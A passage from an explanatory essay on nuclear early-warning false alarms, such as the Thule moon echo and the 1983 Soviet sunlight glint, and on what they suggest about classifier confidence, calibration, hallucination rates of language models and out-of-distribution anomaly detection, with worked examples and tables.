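The designers at Thule had not accounted for the moon, but Oko's designers had considered sunlight from the start, and their protection against it worked on ordinary days. If the reconstruction is broadly right, they missed a combination of sun angle, satellite position and high cloud, although each was familiar on its own.

The alarm looks more like a rare case within a stable distribution, one that the designers' data or calculations happened not to cover, than a case of covariate shift. There is no sign that such combinations became more common after the engineers finished their work. The sun returns to the same positions every year, and Montana's clouds had not changed. The right answer for a reflection had not changed either, since it was never a missile.

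Forden suggests in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service the year before. Podvig's history makes that less persuasive. The satellites had moved into their operational positions early in 1981, so some had already watched the missile fields through two autumn equinoxes. Either no alarm occurred then or nobody has reported one. The sun's position was therefore probably not enough to cause an alarm without the right clouds.

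A better argument for covariate shift comes from the system's earlier history. Until 1981 the satellites followed tracks about 30 degrees farther west, and Podvig thinks they used those tracks to watch test launches from Vandenberg in California. If engineers tuned the software on those views, moving the satellites changed the clouds and sun angles it had to handle. But Podvig doesn't say which data they used, so this is only a possibility.

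Covariate shift often shows up in simple statistics, such as the average brightness of the images, but a rare combination of conditions hardly affects an average, and a random test will usually miss it. Suppose, for illustration, that the sun is in a dangerous position for ten minutes a day on twenty days a year, and that suitable clouds are present on a tenth of those days. The problem then exists for 20 minutes a year, or one minute in 26,280. A test using 1,000 randomly chosen minutes would have about a 4 per cent chance of including any of those 20.

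A systematic search would do much better. Engineers can calculate where the sun and the satellite will be at every minute of the year, then add simulated clouds to each scene, varying their height and how they reflect light. This doesn't depend on luck, but someone has to include mirror-like clouds. An engineer who models every cloud as a white, diffuse surface could simulate the whole year and miss the glint.

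### The second viewing angle

In March 1984, six months after the alarm, the Soviet Union launched an early-warning satellite into geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. By May it was in position over the Atlantic at 24 degrees west. Forden and colleagues write that from then on the Soviet Union could always view the missile fields from two very different angles, at least one of them free of reflections.

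From Montana, the older satellites at the top of their orbits were in the north-east, while the geostationary one was due east. They were about 45 degrees apart along the horizon, so a reflection a few degrees wide could not reach both. This is consistent with Podvig's statement that the new satellite saw launches "at exactly the same angle" as the old ones, which means that both kinds of satellite were close to the horizon as seen from Montana.

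Near the equinoxes the sun sets due west, directly opposite the new satellite in the east, and Podvig notes that direct sunlight or reflections could blind it. The satellites in the north-east would have been well away from that line. The repair therefore needed only two sensors that were unlikely to fail at the same time, and neither had to be immune to the sun.

The Soviet Union already planned to deploy geostationary warning satellites before the alarm. Podvig reports that the government had approved them in 1973. In 1981 it registered seven positions for them with the International Telecommunication Union, the body that coordinates satellite orbits and radio frequencies, and expected to start using some of them in 1982. Forden writes that the Soviet Union apparently deployed these satellites simply to get a second angle, but the dates make it doubtful that the launch was a response to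 the alarm. The alarm may have made the launch more urgent.

Forden and colleagues add that engineers later changed Oko's hardware and software to filter out such reflections, but don't say how. The Soviet satellites sent almost all their data to the ground, so engineers could build a detailed record of natural backgrounds, including rare ones, and test new filters against it.

The American satellites, which looked down on sunlit clouds all the time, relied heavily on motion to tell missiles from clouds. *A Route to Armageddon* (Postol, 2022), a set of lecture slides, describes how computers on the ground check whether the detections left after filtering form a track like a missile's. The test is effective because a missile late in its powered flight covers tens of kilometres in the ten seconds between sweeps, while a cloud in a wind of 180 km an hour moves half a kilometre. The detectors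 are also small, each covering about a square kilometre of the earth, which limits how much reflected sunlight can mix with a missile's signal.

A motion test might not have been enough for Oko, because several clouds brightening one after another along the earth's edge can look a little like movement. Another proposal was to use polarising filters, like those in sunglasses that reduce glare from the sea. Mirror-like reflection tends to polarise light, while the glow of hot exhaust is mostly unpolarised. In 2000 Forden and colleagues were surprised that nobody had tried this for early warning. But reflected light is less strongly polarised at very shallow angles, so the filter would help a satellite looking down more than one looking past the earth's edge.

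Russia may again lack the second angle. *Early warning*, a reference page on the Russian system, lists four newer satellites that may have been working in January 2026 and geostationary ones that were still only planned. According to the page, four can cover all likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten. Postol argues that the new satellites still look past the earth's edge, because they use the same type of orbit as Oko. But a satellite that can look down could use that orbit too.

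RAND, an American research organisation, describes a hypothetical scenario involving the same weakness. Only one Russian satellite can see the northern United States when it detects several flares, and its data don't immediately show whether they are missile launches, fires at oil or gas plants, or sunlight on high clouds. Space debris destroys the satellite before it can look again. The scenario shows why a second view matters most when a reading is ambiguous.

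### Glint in fire and meteor detection

Satellites that look for wildfires have almost the same problem, because many of them use an infrared band near 4 micrometres. At that wavelength the sun's surface is about 40 times as bright, area for area, as a fire at 1,000 K (roughly 730 °C). Still water reflects about 2 per cent of the light from high overhead, so a pond that reflects the sun toward the satellite can look nearly as bright as a fire of the same size.

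NASA's standard fire-detection software for MODIS, a pair of instruments launched in 1999 and 2002, deals with this by calculating a glint angle, g. This is the angle between the direction of the satellite and the direction in which a level mirror would send the sunlight:

cos g = cos v cos s − sin v sin s cos φ

Here v and s are the angles of the satellite and the sun from the vertical, and φ is the difference between their compass directions. If g is below 2 degrees, the software rejects the possible fire outright. It also rejects possible fires with g up to 12 degrees if water is nearby, because waves tilt parts of the surface and spread the reflection.

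A rule of this kind would have kept all five reports in the 1983 alarm. The satellite was on the horizon, so v is 90 degrees. The sun was about 50 degrees from the vertical, and the compass directions of the sun and the satellite differed by about 154 degrees. The formula gives a glint angle of about 46 degrees, far outside the range that the software rejects. If tilted crystals did cause the alarm, the rule would have failed because it assumes that mirrors are level. A fire detector's glint test can miss reflections from solar panels and sloping metal roofs for the same reason.

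A strict glint test also rejects real fires. If the software rejected every detection within 12 degrees of a mirror reflection, whether or not water was nearby, it would miss every fire in that area until the sun's angle changed. Requiring extra evidence of glint, such as nearby water or strong reflection in visible light, keeps more of the fires but lets through more glints.

Meteor detection is a slightly different task, because the signal is a flash of light instead of steady heat. The Geostationary Lightning Mapper, an instrument on American weather satellites, takes about 500 images a second in a narrow band of near-infrared light. It was built for lightning but also records bright meteors and sunlight reflected from water and cloud. NASA researchers have trained classifiers to pick out the meteors, using examples that people have checked. A learned classifier has an advantage over a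 single cut-off on brightness or angle because it can combine several clues, such as how quickly the light rises and fades and whether its source moves.

Randomly dividing examples between training and test data can lead researchers to overestimate how well such a classifier handles glint. A geostationary satellite can record a nearly identical reflection at about the same place and time of day on several days in a row. A random split will put some of those days in the training data and others in the test data, so the classifier may be tested on reflections almost identical to those it was trained on. A fairer test would hold back a whole season, or all the data from another satellite.

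The overall error rate can also hide the problem. Suppose a test contains 10,000 events, including 10 of an unusual kind of glint, and the classifier mistakes all 10 for meteors. Those mistakes add only 0.1 percentage points to its error rate, even though it gets every glint of that kind wrong. To measure how well a detector handles glint, researchers have to report its errors on glint separately and include enough examples from different sun angles to make the figure meaningful.

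## What a warning system's stated confidence means

Retellings of the two best-known false alarms often include the system's stated confidence. The American system supposedly reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty in 1960, and the Soviet computer supposedly gave its warning the highest reliability in 1983. It is hard to say how wrong either statement was, because people use "confidence" for at least four different quantities.

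Signal strength, which the needle on the DEW Line's dial showed, is how far a signal rises above the background. A strong signal is unlikely to be random noise, but it may still be an echo from the moon.

The detection probability is the chance of an alarm given an attack. Engineers can estimate it by flying their own aircraft past the radar and counting how many it detects.

A commander needs to know the chance of an attack given an alarm. That chance can be tiny even when the probability of detecting an attack is nearly 100 per cent, just as nearly all dogs have four legs but most four-legged animals aren't dogs.

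A classifier calculates a score for each category it can assign. Programs often print this score as a percentage, but someone has to check it against results before treating it as a probability.

### The DEW Line's 99.9 per cent

According to Naka and Ward, the DEW Line's radars were required to detect a bomber or a raid with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent by the time the aircraft crossed the line. This detection probability does not measure how often an alarm would turn out to be a bomber.

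If a radar has a 90 per cent chance of detecting an aircraft on each sweep, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it three times in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The radar can therefore reach 99.9 per cent detection over three sweeps without reaching it on any single sweep. The misses are not independent when an aircraft flies below the beam, because every sweep will miss it.

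A 1958 test measured both the detection probability and the share of alarms that were genuine. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) reports that American bombers and tanker aircraft made 73 flights through the line between May and September. The chain of search radars detected all 73, operators reported 72, and 71 of those reports reached the command centres properly.

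During the same test, the search radars' automatic system raised about 9,750 alarms, and assessors judged only 14 per cent of them genuine. They suspected that clouds, ice and electronic interference, among other causes, had set off the rest. The Flutter radars, which covered the low-altitude gaps, did worse. At times they raised four false alarms a minute, and their operators lost confidence in them.

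Detecting all 73 flights is also weaker evidence than it looks. A line that missed 4 per cent of aircraft would have about a 5 per cent chance of detecting all 73. To show 99.9 per cent detection with the usual 95 per cent confidence, the Air Force would have needed about 3,000 flights without a miss.

The false alarms come to about 67 a day, if the count covers the whole line for the whole test. About half of the 57 sites had search radars, so each of those averaged a little over two a day. The designers had aimed for one a day from receiver noise alone, so the alarm may have performed roughly as they intended, even though about six alarms in seven were false.

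None of the alarms was caused by an attack, including those counted as "genuine". The genuine alarms made up 14 per cent of 9,750, or about 1,365. That is far more than the 73 flights, so some flights must have set off several alarms or the radars must also have detected other aircraft.

### Where the figure for Thule comes from

Wright gives no source for the 99.9 per cent figure. The journalist Eric Schlosser had used it two years earlier in *Command and Control* (2013). He applied it to the alarm level, writing that level five meant a 99.9 per cent certainty that the United States was under missile attack.

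Older accounts, including Ray's, don't support the number. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, a press report from more than a year after the alarm, describes the false signal as a single missile, whereas Wright describes a massive attack. Schlosser's book, published 53 years after the event, is therefore the earliest of these sources to give the figure.

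The equipment also makes it unlikely that a computer in Colorado calculated a live percentage from Thule's data on 5 October. Ray lists what the display at Colorado Springs showed, including launch and impact areas, the time to the next impact, a five-minute summary of the threat and the alarm level. The list doesn't include a probability of attack, though Ray doesn't present it as complete. The data links from Thule were finished only in December 1960, and a historical summary by NORAD dates fully automatic operation to 31 January 1961.

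If Schlosser is right, someone had assigned the 99.9 percent figure to level five in advance. In that case it resembles a classifier's output score, since the system put the signals in a category that already had a percentage. Schlosser and Wright both present the figure as the chance of an attack given an alarm. For that to be accurate, 999 of every 1,000 such alarms would have to be real attacks, but no such attack has ever happened.

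The number could also have begun as a detection requirement. Naka and Ward write that experience with the DEW Line, including how certainty of detection related to false alarms, helped engineers set the parameters of Thule's search radars. A requirement of 99.9 per cent detection might have carried over and later become 99.9 per cent certainty of attack. This is a guess, but it would explain why the same figure appears in both places. Signal strength is the least likely meaning, because radar engineers normally express it as a ratio or in decibels.

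### The "highest" reliability of 1983

The account of the 1983 reading comes from Petrov, the duty officer. He recalled in a 2013 BBC interview that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", a grade rather than a percentage.

Later retellings described the computers' confidence more precisely. An article collected in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about failures of automated systems, quotes the BBC interview and says the computers gave their highest possible confidence that America had fired nuclear weapons. Another article in the database says the computer calculated a 100 per cent probability of attack.

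An older description suggests that the grade measured signal strength. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) quotes a passage, apparently from David Hoffman's 1999 interview with Petrov in The Washington Post, in which the computer concluded that a missile had been launched after "weighing the signal against static". A high grade would then mean that the detector had received something much brighter than its background. Sunlight on clouds can be very bright, so the grade could have been correct even though the warning was false.

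The grade could also have been a score for how well the signal matched a stored pattern of a launch. It is less likely to have been the chance of an attack. The Soviet system sorted its alarms by level, but Podvig lists the levels as a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch, which describe the size of an attack rather than its probability. Podvig writes that alarms reached the General Staff's command post with some regularity. A computer that estimated the chance of a real attack would have had to account for those earlier false alarms.

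"Reliability" may even have referred to the equipment. The crew checked the hardware and software that night and found no malfunction.

### From detection rate to the chance of an attack

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, connects the chance of an alarm given an attack with the chance of an attack given an alarm. Let p be the chance of an attack on a given day, d the chance that the system detects it, and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. Then

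P(attack given alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The top line is the chance of a true alarm, and the bottom line is the chance of any alarm, true or false.

Suppose the probability p of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack in 274 years. Suppose also that the system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100 million days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 999 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms. About 1 per cent of its alarms would therefore be caused by real attacks.

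Both the detection rate and the record on quiet days are 99.9 per cent in this example, so a manufacturer could honestly call the system 99.9 per cent accurate. The low figure comes from the base rate, p. Changing only the base rate gives very different results:

| Chance of an attack on a given day | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---:|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
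| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% |

The same alarm is almost certainly false on an ordinary day but probably true on a day when an attack was already quite likely. Nobody knows the true base rate of attacks, so the last column can't be more precise than someone's judgement about world politics.

Raising the detection rate d from 99.9 per cent to 100 per cent leaves the probability that an alarm means an attack at about 1 per cent, but cutting false alarms to one day in 10,000 raises it to 9 per cent. For that probability to reach 99.9 per cent at the original base rate, the system could raise only one false alarm in 100 million days, or about 274,000 years, a rate too low for any test to establish directly.

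Odds are often easier to work with. In the example, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by d/f, which is 999, so odds of about 1 to 100,000 become about 1 to 100. If a second sensor of the same quality also raises an alarm, and its false alarms are independent of the first sensor's, it multiplies the odds by 999 again. The odds are then about 10 to 1 in favour of an attack, a probability of about 91 per cent. If the same natural event can set off both sensors, the second alarm adds much less evidence, and may add none.

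Natural causes also make the average value of f misleading. A radar that raises an alarm whenever the moon rises has a false-alarm probability near 100 per cent at moonrise, even if it rarely raises a false alarm at other times. An alarm at moonrise multiplies the odds of an attack by about one, so it gives almost no information. The right value of f is the one for the current conditions, which designers can't know if they have overlooked a natural signal.

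### Scores that have to add up to one

A modern image classifier usually ends with a calculation called softmax. For each class the network produces a raw score, which can be any number, and softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

score for class k = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Here z₁ to zₙ are the raw scores for the n classes. Suppose a classifier's only classes are missile, aircraft and satellite, and its raw scores for a signal are 4, 1 and 0. Raising e to each score gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by the total gives 94 per cent for missile, 5 per cent for aircraft and 2 per cent for satellite, after rounding.

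The classifier's results must add up to one because each is a share of the same total, and there is no share for "none of these". If the signal comes from the moon, the classifier still divides 100 per cent among missile, aircraft and satellite. It could in principle give each a third, but ordinary training includes no moon echoes that would teach it to do so.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw scores, which might have helped. Raw scores of −4, −7 and −8 give exactly the same percentages as 4, 1 and 0, because only the differences between them matter. An input that produces low raw scores for every class can therefore be labelled a missile with 94 per cent confidence. Some out-of-distribution detectors use the raw scores for this reason. Engineers can add a class called "other", but they then have to find examples for it.

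Even on familiar inputs, a classifier's stated confidence depends on the base rate in its training data, because training encourages its scores to match the frequencies there. Suppose half of the training examples are attacks, and a classifier perfectly calibrated on that mix gives a signal a 99.9 per cent probability of being an attack. In use, where attacks occur on one day in 100,000, the same signal has only about a 1 per cent probability of being an attack, as in the Bayes example. This is the label shift described in the first section, and engineers can correct for it if they know the new base rate and the signals from each class haven't changed.

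### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a common kind of network, the ReLU network, becomes almost completely confident on inputs far enough from its training data (*Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem*). A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

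A network built from these units divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every raw score is a linear function of the input. If all the numbers in an input are multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on each class's score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes are exactly tied, the gap between the leader and the others grows without limit. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives the leader a confidence of 99.3 per cent, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995 per cent.

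The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have scores that change in exactly the same way within a region. It doesn't show that a network will be confident about every strange input, or which class it will choose. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel brightness has a maximum. Many current networks rescale their signals between layers, which can remove the effect of making an input larger, so the proof doesn't apply to them as it stands.

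The moon's echo at Thule was thousands of times as strong as a warhead's. A ReLU network trained only on missiles and aircraft, with raw echo power as its input, might have become more confident as the echo grew stronger, although the receiver's maximum output would have capped that input.

The paper proposed training networks to give low confidence on images of random noise and on images very similar to them. This lowered the networks' confidence on many unfamiliar images, but it can't change how they behave extremely far from the training data, because they are still made of straight-line pieces.

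### Calibration when conditions change

A warning system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure calibration, researchers group predictions by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. If a classifier labels 1,000 images with about 90 per cent confidence and gets only 700 right, it is overconfident by about 20 percentage points. Nobody can measure the calibration of nuclear attack warnings this way, because there are no real attacks to count.

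A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, chosen to make the confidence match the results on held-back examples. Dividing the scores 4, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the confidence in the leading class from 94 to 74 per cent. The order of the classes stays the same, so the classifier makes the same mistakes with less confidence.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested how changes in the data affect calibration. They trained classifiers on standard image collections, then tested them on images with increasingly severe blur, noise and other damage. They also ran tests on text and advertising data. As the shift grew, the classifiers became less accurate and less well calibrated, whichever method the researchers used to estimate uncertainty.

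Good calibration on ordinary test data did not reliably predict good calibration under shift. Temperature scaling worked well on the original kind of data but lost much of its advantage on damaged images, because a temperature chosen using clear images contains no information about blurred ones. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks generally held up best. The networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, which lowers the confidence of the average.

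Those results describe the networks of 2019. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) examined newer image models, including ConvNeXt and EVA, and found that they tended to be underconfident on familiar kinds of images and that their calibration improved under shift. One possible reason is that the shift lowered their accuracy towards their stated confidence. If a model states 70 per cent confidence but is right 80 per cent of the time, a shift that lowers its accuracy to 70 per cent makes it perfectly calibrated, even though it has become worse at the task. Corrections such as temperature scaling worked well on familiar data, but under severe shift they became less reliable and sometimes made calibration worse.

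Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, can classify pictures without training on a fixed list of classes. A user supplies a caption for each possible class, and the model compares the picture with every caption. It usually applies softmax to the results, which makes the scores add up to one across those captions. The scores still add up to one when the right caption is missing, just as a classifier's scores do when its list of classes leaves out the moon.

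Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) found in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* that such models were not well calibrated as supplied. Temperature scaling consistently improved their calibration, even when the researchers chose the temperature on one kind of image or set of labels and tested it on another. These results are more encouraging than those from 2019. However, the test images still belonged to one of the available classes, so the results don't show what a model would do with an object that none of the captions describes.

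### When language models guess

A language model can decline to answer a question, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess instead. The firm defines a model's "hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, as the share of questions the model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

The leading models differ widely. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The models ran at different effort settings, so small differences would mean little, but the rates differ by as much as 55 percentage points.

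A high hallucination rate doesn't show that a model's confidence is miscalibrated. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions and knows the answers to 600. For each of the other 400, it has a best guess and correctly puts the chance of being right at 25 per cent, so its calibration is perfect. If it answers all 400, it gets 100 right and 300 wrong. Its hallucination rate is then 100 per cent, because it guessed on every question it failed to answer correctly. If it declines all 400, the rate is zero, although its calibration is the same.

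A low rate can also hide overconfidence. Suppose another model is asked 1,000 questions. It declines 500 and answers the other 500 with a stated confidence of 99 per cent each time, getting 480 right. Of the 520 questions it did not answer correctly, it answered 20 wrongly, a rate of about 4 per cent. But 4 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong, while its stated confidence implied that only 1 per cent would be.

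The hallucination rate depends on the model's threshold for answering as well as on what the model has learned. If a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses c points and declining to answer scores zero, a model maximises its expected score by answering only when its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). With no penalty for wrong answers, it should always guess. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only when that chance is above 50 per cent, and with a penalty of nine points, only when it is above 90 per cent.

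## Could an anomaly detector have caught these inputs?

A classifier whose only categories are missile, aircraft and satellite has to put the moon in one of them. Engineers can add a second program that judges whether an input belongs in any category by scoring how unfamiliar it is. If the score passes a threshold, the system abstains, meaning it hands the input to a person instead of classifying it.

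Anomaly detection means finding anything that doesn't fit a model of normal data. It uses largely the same methods as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means finding inputs from outside the training distribution.

### Five ways to score an input

The simplest method uses the classifier's own confidence, the largest of its softmax scores:

maximum softmax score = the largest p(k | x) over all classes k

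A simple detector flags an input when the classifier's highest class score is low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this method still competes with more elaborate ones. It misses any input that is unlike the training data but still gets a high score.

The energy score uses the raw scores before softmax discards their overall level:

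E(x) = −log(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the same 94 per cent confidence as −4, −7 and −8, but the two sets have energies of −4.1 and 3.9 respectively. The higher energy marks the second input as less familiar.

A third method measures distance. Just before its raw scores, a network computes a list of numbers called features, written f(x) here. The squared Mahalanobis distance compares them with the average features μ of each class:

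D²(x) = the smallest value, over all classes, of (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9. An input two standard deviations above average on both has a squared distance of about 4, but an input two above on one and two below on the other has a squared distance of 80. The distance can therefore be large for an unusual combination of values even when each value is ordinary on its own.

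The fourth method trains a generative model to estimate how probable an input is, then flags any input x with a low log-likelihood, log p(x).

The last method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Because it has practised only on normal data, it should rebuild foreign inputs badly. The score is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the input x and the rebuilt version x̂:

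‖x − x̂‖² = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + …

### Two measures of success

One of the two figures researchers usually report for a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen foreign input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent, and random guessing scores 50 per cent.

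The other figure, FPR@95, is the share of foreign inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of normal inputs. FPR stands for "false-positive rate". A "positive" here is a normal input, so a foreign input that the detector accepts is a false positive. In a warning system, the same error would be a miss.

Suppose 20 normal inputs have the whole numbers from 1 to 20 as their anomaly scores, and five foreign inputs have scores of 6.5, 15.5, 19.5, 25 and 30. The foreign inputs outscore 6, 15, 19, 20 and 20 of the normal ones, respectively. The foreign input therefore has the higher score in 80 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 80 per cent. A threshold just above 19 accepts 19 of the 20 normal inputs. It also accepts two of the five foreign inputs, those at 6.5 and 15.5, so FPR@95 is 40 per cent.

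Neither figure is much help in judging a detector for a system that must almost never raise a false alarm. At the DEW Line's rate of 1,728,000 decisions a day, a detector that rejects 5 per cent of normal inputs would raise 86,400 false alarms a day.

Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach (2023), in *MCROOD*, compared four of these methods on real recordings from a small indoor radar. The normal inputs were people sitting, standing or walking. The foreign ones were moving household objects such as fans, curtains, toy cars and vacuum cleaners. These are the AUROC figures, in per cent, with the first three methods applied to the same 50-layer classifier:

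| Method | Sitting | Standing | Walking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum softmax score | 47 | 41 | 95 |
| Energy | 49 | 41 | 95 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97 | 90 | 83 |
| Reconstruction error | 97 | 92 | 97 |

The reconstruction method scored 92 per cent for standing people, but it still missed about half the objects at the FPR@95 threshold, where its false positive rate was 51 per cent.

The choice of input mattered even more than the choice of method. The figures above come from images that combine 50 radar frames, or about 2.5 seconds, which is long enough to register a person's breathing. On single frames, the reconstruction method's AUROC fell to 13 per cent for sitting people and 21 per cent for standing ones, meaning that in most comparisons the method rated the household object as more normal than the person.

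### The four natural signals

Suppose engineers had trained an anomaly detector for each of the old sensors on ordinary recordings and test flights of the target, but with no examples of the natural signal that later caused false alarms.

At Thule, a detector that examined one echo at a time could easily have accepted the moon's echo as normal. The apparent range was plausible for a missile, and the pulse had kept much of its shape, so an autoencoder might have rebuilt it well. The echo was unusually strong, like one from an object of several thousand square metres at a missile's distance, but such an echo can push a network's raw scores up, which would make the moon look more familiar to the energy method. Speed would have distinguished the moon from a missile, but only if the detector received whole tracks instead of single echoes. If the missiles in the training data averaged 5 km a second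 with a standard deviation of 1, the moon's 0.2 km a second or less would be nearly five standard deviations too slow.

An aurora is the opposite case, since it can look normal in any small patch but not as a whole. A patch can return an echo at an aircraft's speed, so a detector that tests one patch at a time may find nothing wrong. A detector that examined the whole radar display would easily flag the aurora, because the echoes cover far too large an area and move at too many different speeds. But the flag would stay on for as long as the aurora lasted and would also cover any bomber flying through it. The crew would know the display was unreliable and would still have to find the aircraft.

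A flock of birds is the hardest of the four to catch, because its speed and echo size can match those of a small drone. Micro-Doppler would probably help less than it does with a single bird, since the birds flap out of step and their wing-beats blur together.

Sunlight on clouds in 1983 would have looked normal in brightness, infrared band and position near the edge of the earth. Its behaviour over time should have been different, since a missile climbs steadily and a cloud does not. The computer's report also did not match the operators' visual picture. Mahalanobis distance is good at detecting that kind of mismatch if both readings are among its features.

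So a detector could probably have flagged the moon and the glint if its inputs had included speed, duration or data from a second telescope. But the engineers would have had to choose those inputs before they knew why they would need them.

### No recording of a nuclear attack

An anomaly detector flags unusual inputs. No sensor has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, so a detector trained on normal data would flag both a real attack and the moon.

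If the system suppresses flagged inputs as natural oddities, it may miss the only real attack it ever encounters, but treating them all as attacks would raise an alarm at every new natural signal. The system can avoid both errors by abstaining and passing the input to a person, who then has a few minutes to decide whether it is an attack.

Li and colleagues explain the gap with Bayes' rule. Apart from a constant, the probability that an input is foreign, given what it looks like, depends on a ratio:

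p(x | foreign) / p(x | normal)

A model of normal data supplies only the denominator of a likelihood ratio. A warning system also needs models of attacks and of harmless surprises, because an input that is foreign to the normal data could be either. Suppose a signal has a probability of one in a million under the model of ordinary background and one in a thousand under a model of attack. The signal is then a thousand times more probable under attack than under ordinary background. But if the rising moon produces that signal nine times in ten, the signal is 900 times more probable under the moon than under attack. The comparison can include the moon only if someone has thought of it.

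The obvious remedy is to train on examples of attacks. Hodge and colleagues report that detectors trained on labelled foreign examples tend to do better than those trained without them, but only if the examples are complete and relevant. There is something to work with, because satellites and radars have recorded many test launches and some large attacks with conventional missiles, such as Iran's on Israel in October 2024. To simulate a nuclear attack, engineers could combine these recordings. The result would leave out whatever happens only in a nuclear war, such as the effects of the first nuclear explosions on the sensors. A detector trained on such data might reject a real attack for not looking enough like the simulated one. (Wentworth's proposal avoids made-up attacks, but it too would have no real nuclear missile attack to be checked against.)

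Such training can fail on foreign inputs that differ from the training examples. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "foreign" class made of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than anything in the foreign class. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting foreign text, notes that it is hard to find training examples that fully represent the foreign inputs a system will meet in use. Researchers therefore often use a large and varied collection as a stand-in.

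### When the anomaly is the target

The lack of attack data matters less if the operators want to know about anything unusual. Operators of a ship-detecting radar do, since almost any object on the sea is worth checking.

Rouzoumka and colleagues trained an autoencoder on radar echoes from background alone, so that any target counts as an anomaly. Each input is a set of 16 complex numbers, one for each band of Doppler shift, which record the strength of the returning wave and where it is in its cycle. The network rebuilds these numbers, and the reconstruction error is the anomaly score. The researchers set the threshold by running the network on more target-free data and choosing the score that only 1 per cent of it exceeded.

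In simulated clutter with a few very strong echoes, mixed with receiver noise, the network detected targets with roughly half to two-thirds of the strength that a leading classical detector needed (about 2 to 3 decibels weaker). Real sea echoes from two recordings off South Africa were harder. On both recordings, the network did worse than the classical detector for targets with almost no Doppler shift, where the sea's echo is strongest. It improved when the researchers rescaled each input beforehand using echoes from neighbouring ranges, much as an adaptive threshold does.

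The best results there came from combining the two detectors. For each one, the researchers worked out p, the share of background that would score at least as high, and then calculated

S = −(w log p₁ + (1 − w) log p₂)

where w sets how much weight the classical detector gets. Because the two detectors process the same echo, they can go wrong together. The researchers therefore set the threshold for S from background data that had passed through both. On one recording the combination saved 1 to 2 decibels over the classical detector alone, and on the other 0.5 to 1. Without the rescaling, adding the network sometimes made things slightly worse.

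A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would have meant 17,280 alarms a day on a DEW Line radar. To set a threshold for one false alarm a day by the same method, engineers would need more than three months of target-free recordings, and the background would have to stay the same throughout. Each day's recording would contain only about one input above the right threshold, and they would need around 100 such inputs to estimate the rate to within 10 per cent.

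A ship radar has to detect anything that isn't sea, but an air-defence radar often has to distinguish one kind of aircraft from others like it. Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues (2022), in *Near Out-of-Distribution Detection for Low-Resolution Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, tested the second task with simulated helicopters and drones. The four classes differed only in whether the aircraft had one, two, four or six rotor blades. Each class had 3,000 examples, each recording how the Doppler pattern changed over 64 bursts of 64 pulses. They treated one class at a time as normal and the other three as anomalies.

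Their main method, Deep SVDD, trains a network Φ to map all normal examples close to one central point c. It does this by making the average of ‖Φ(x) − c‖² as small as possible, and an input's distance from c is then its anomaly score. If a few labelled foreign examples are available, the training also pushes those away from c. The researchers repeated the test with two classes together as normal:

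| Training data | AUROC, one normal class | AUROC, two normal classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal examples only | 83% | 78% |
| The same, with 1% foreign examples mixed in by mistake | 81% | 76% |
| Normal examples plus 1% labelled foreign ones | 94% | 94% |
| The same, plus rotated copies of the normal examples | 95% | 94% |

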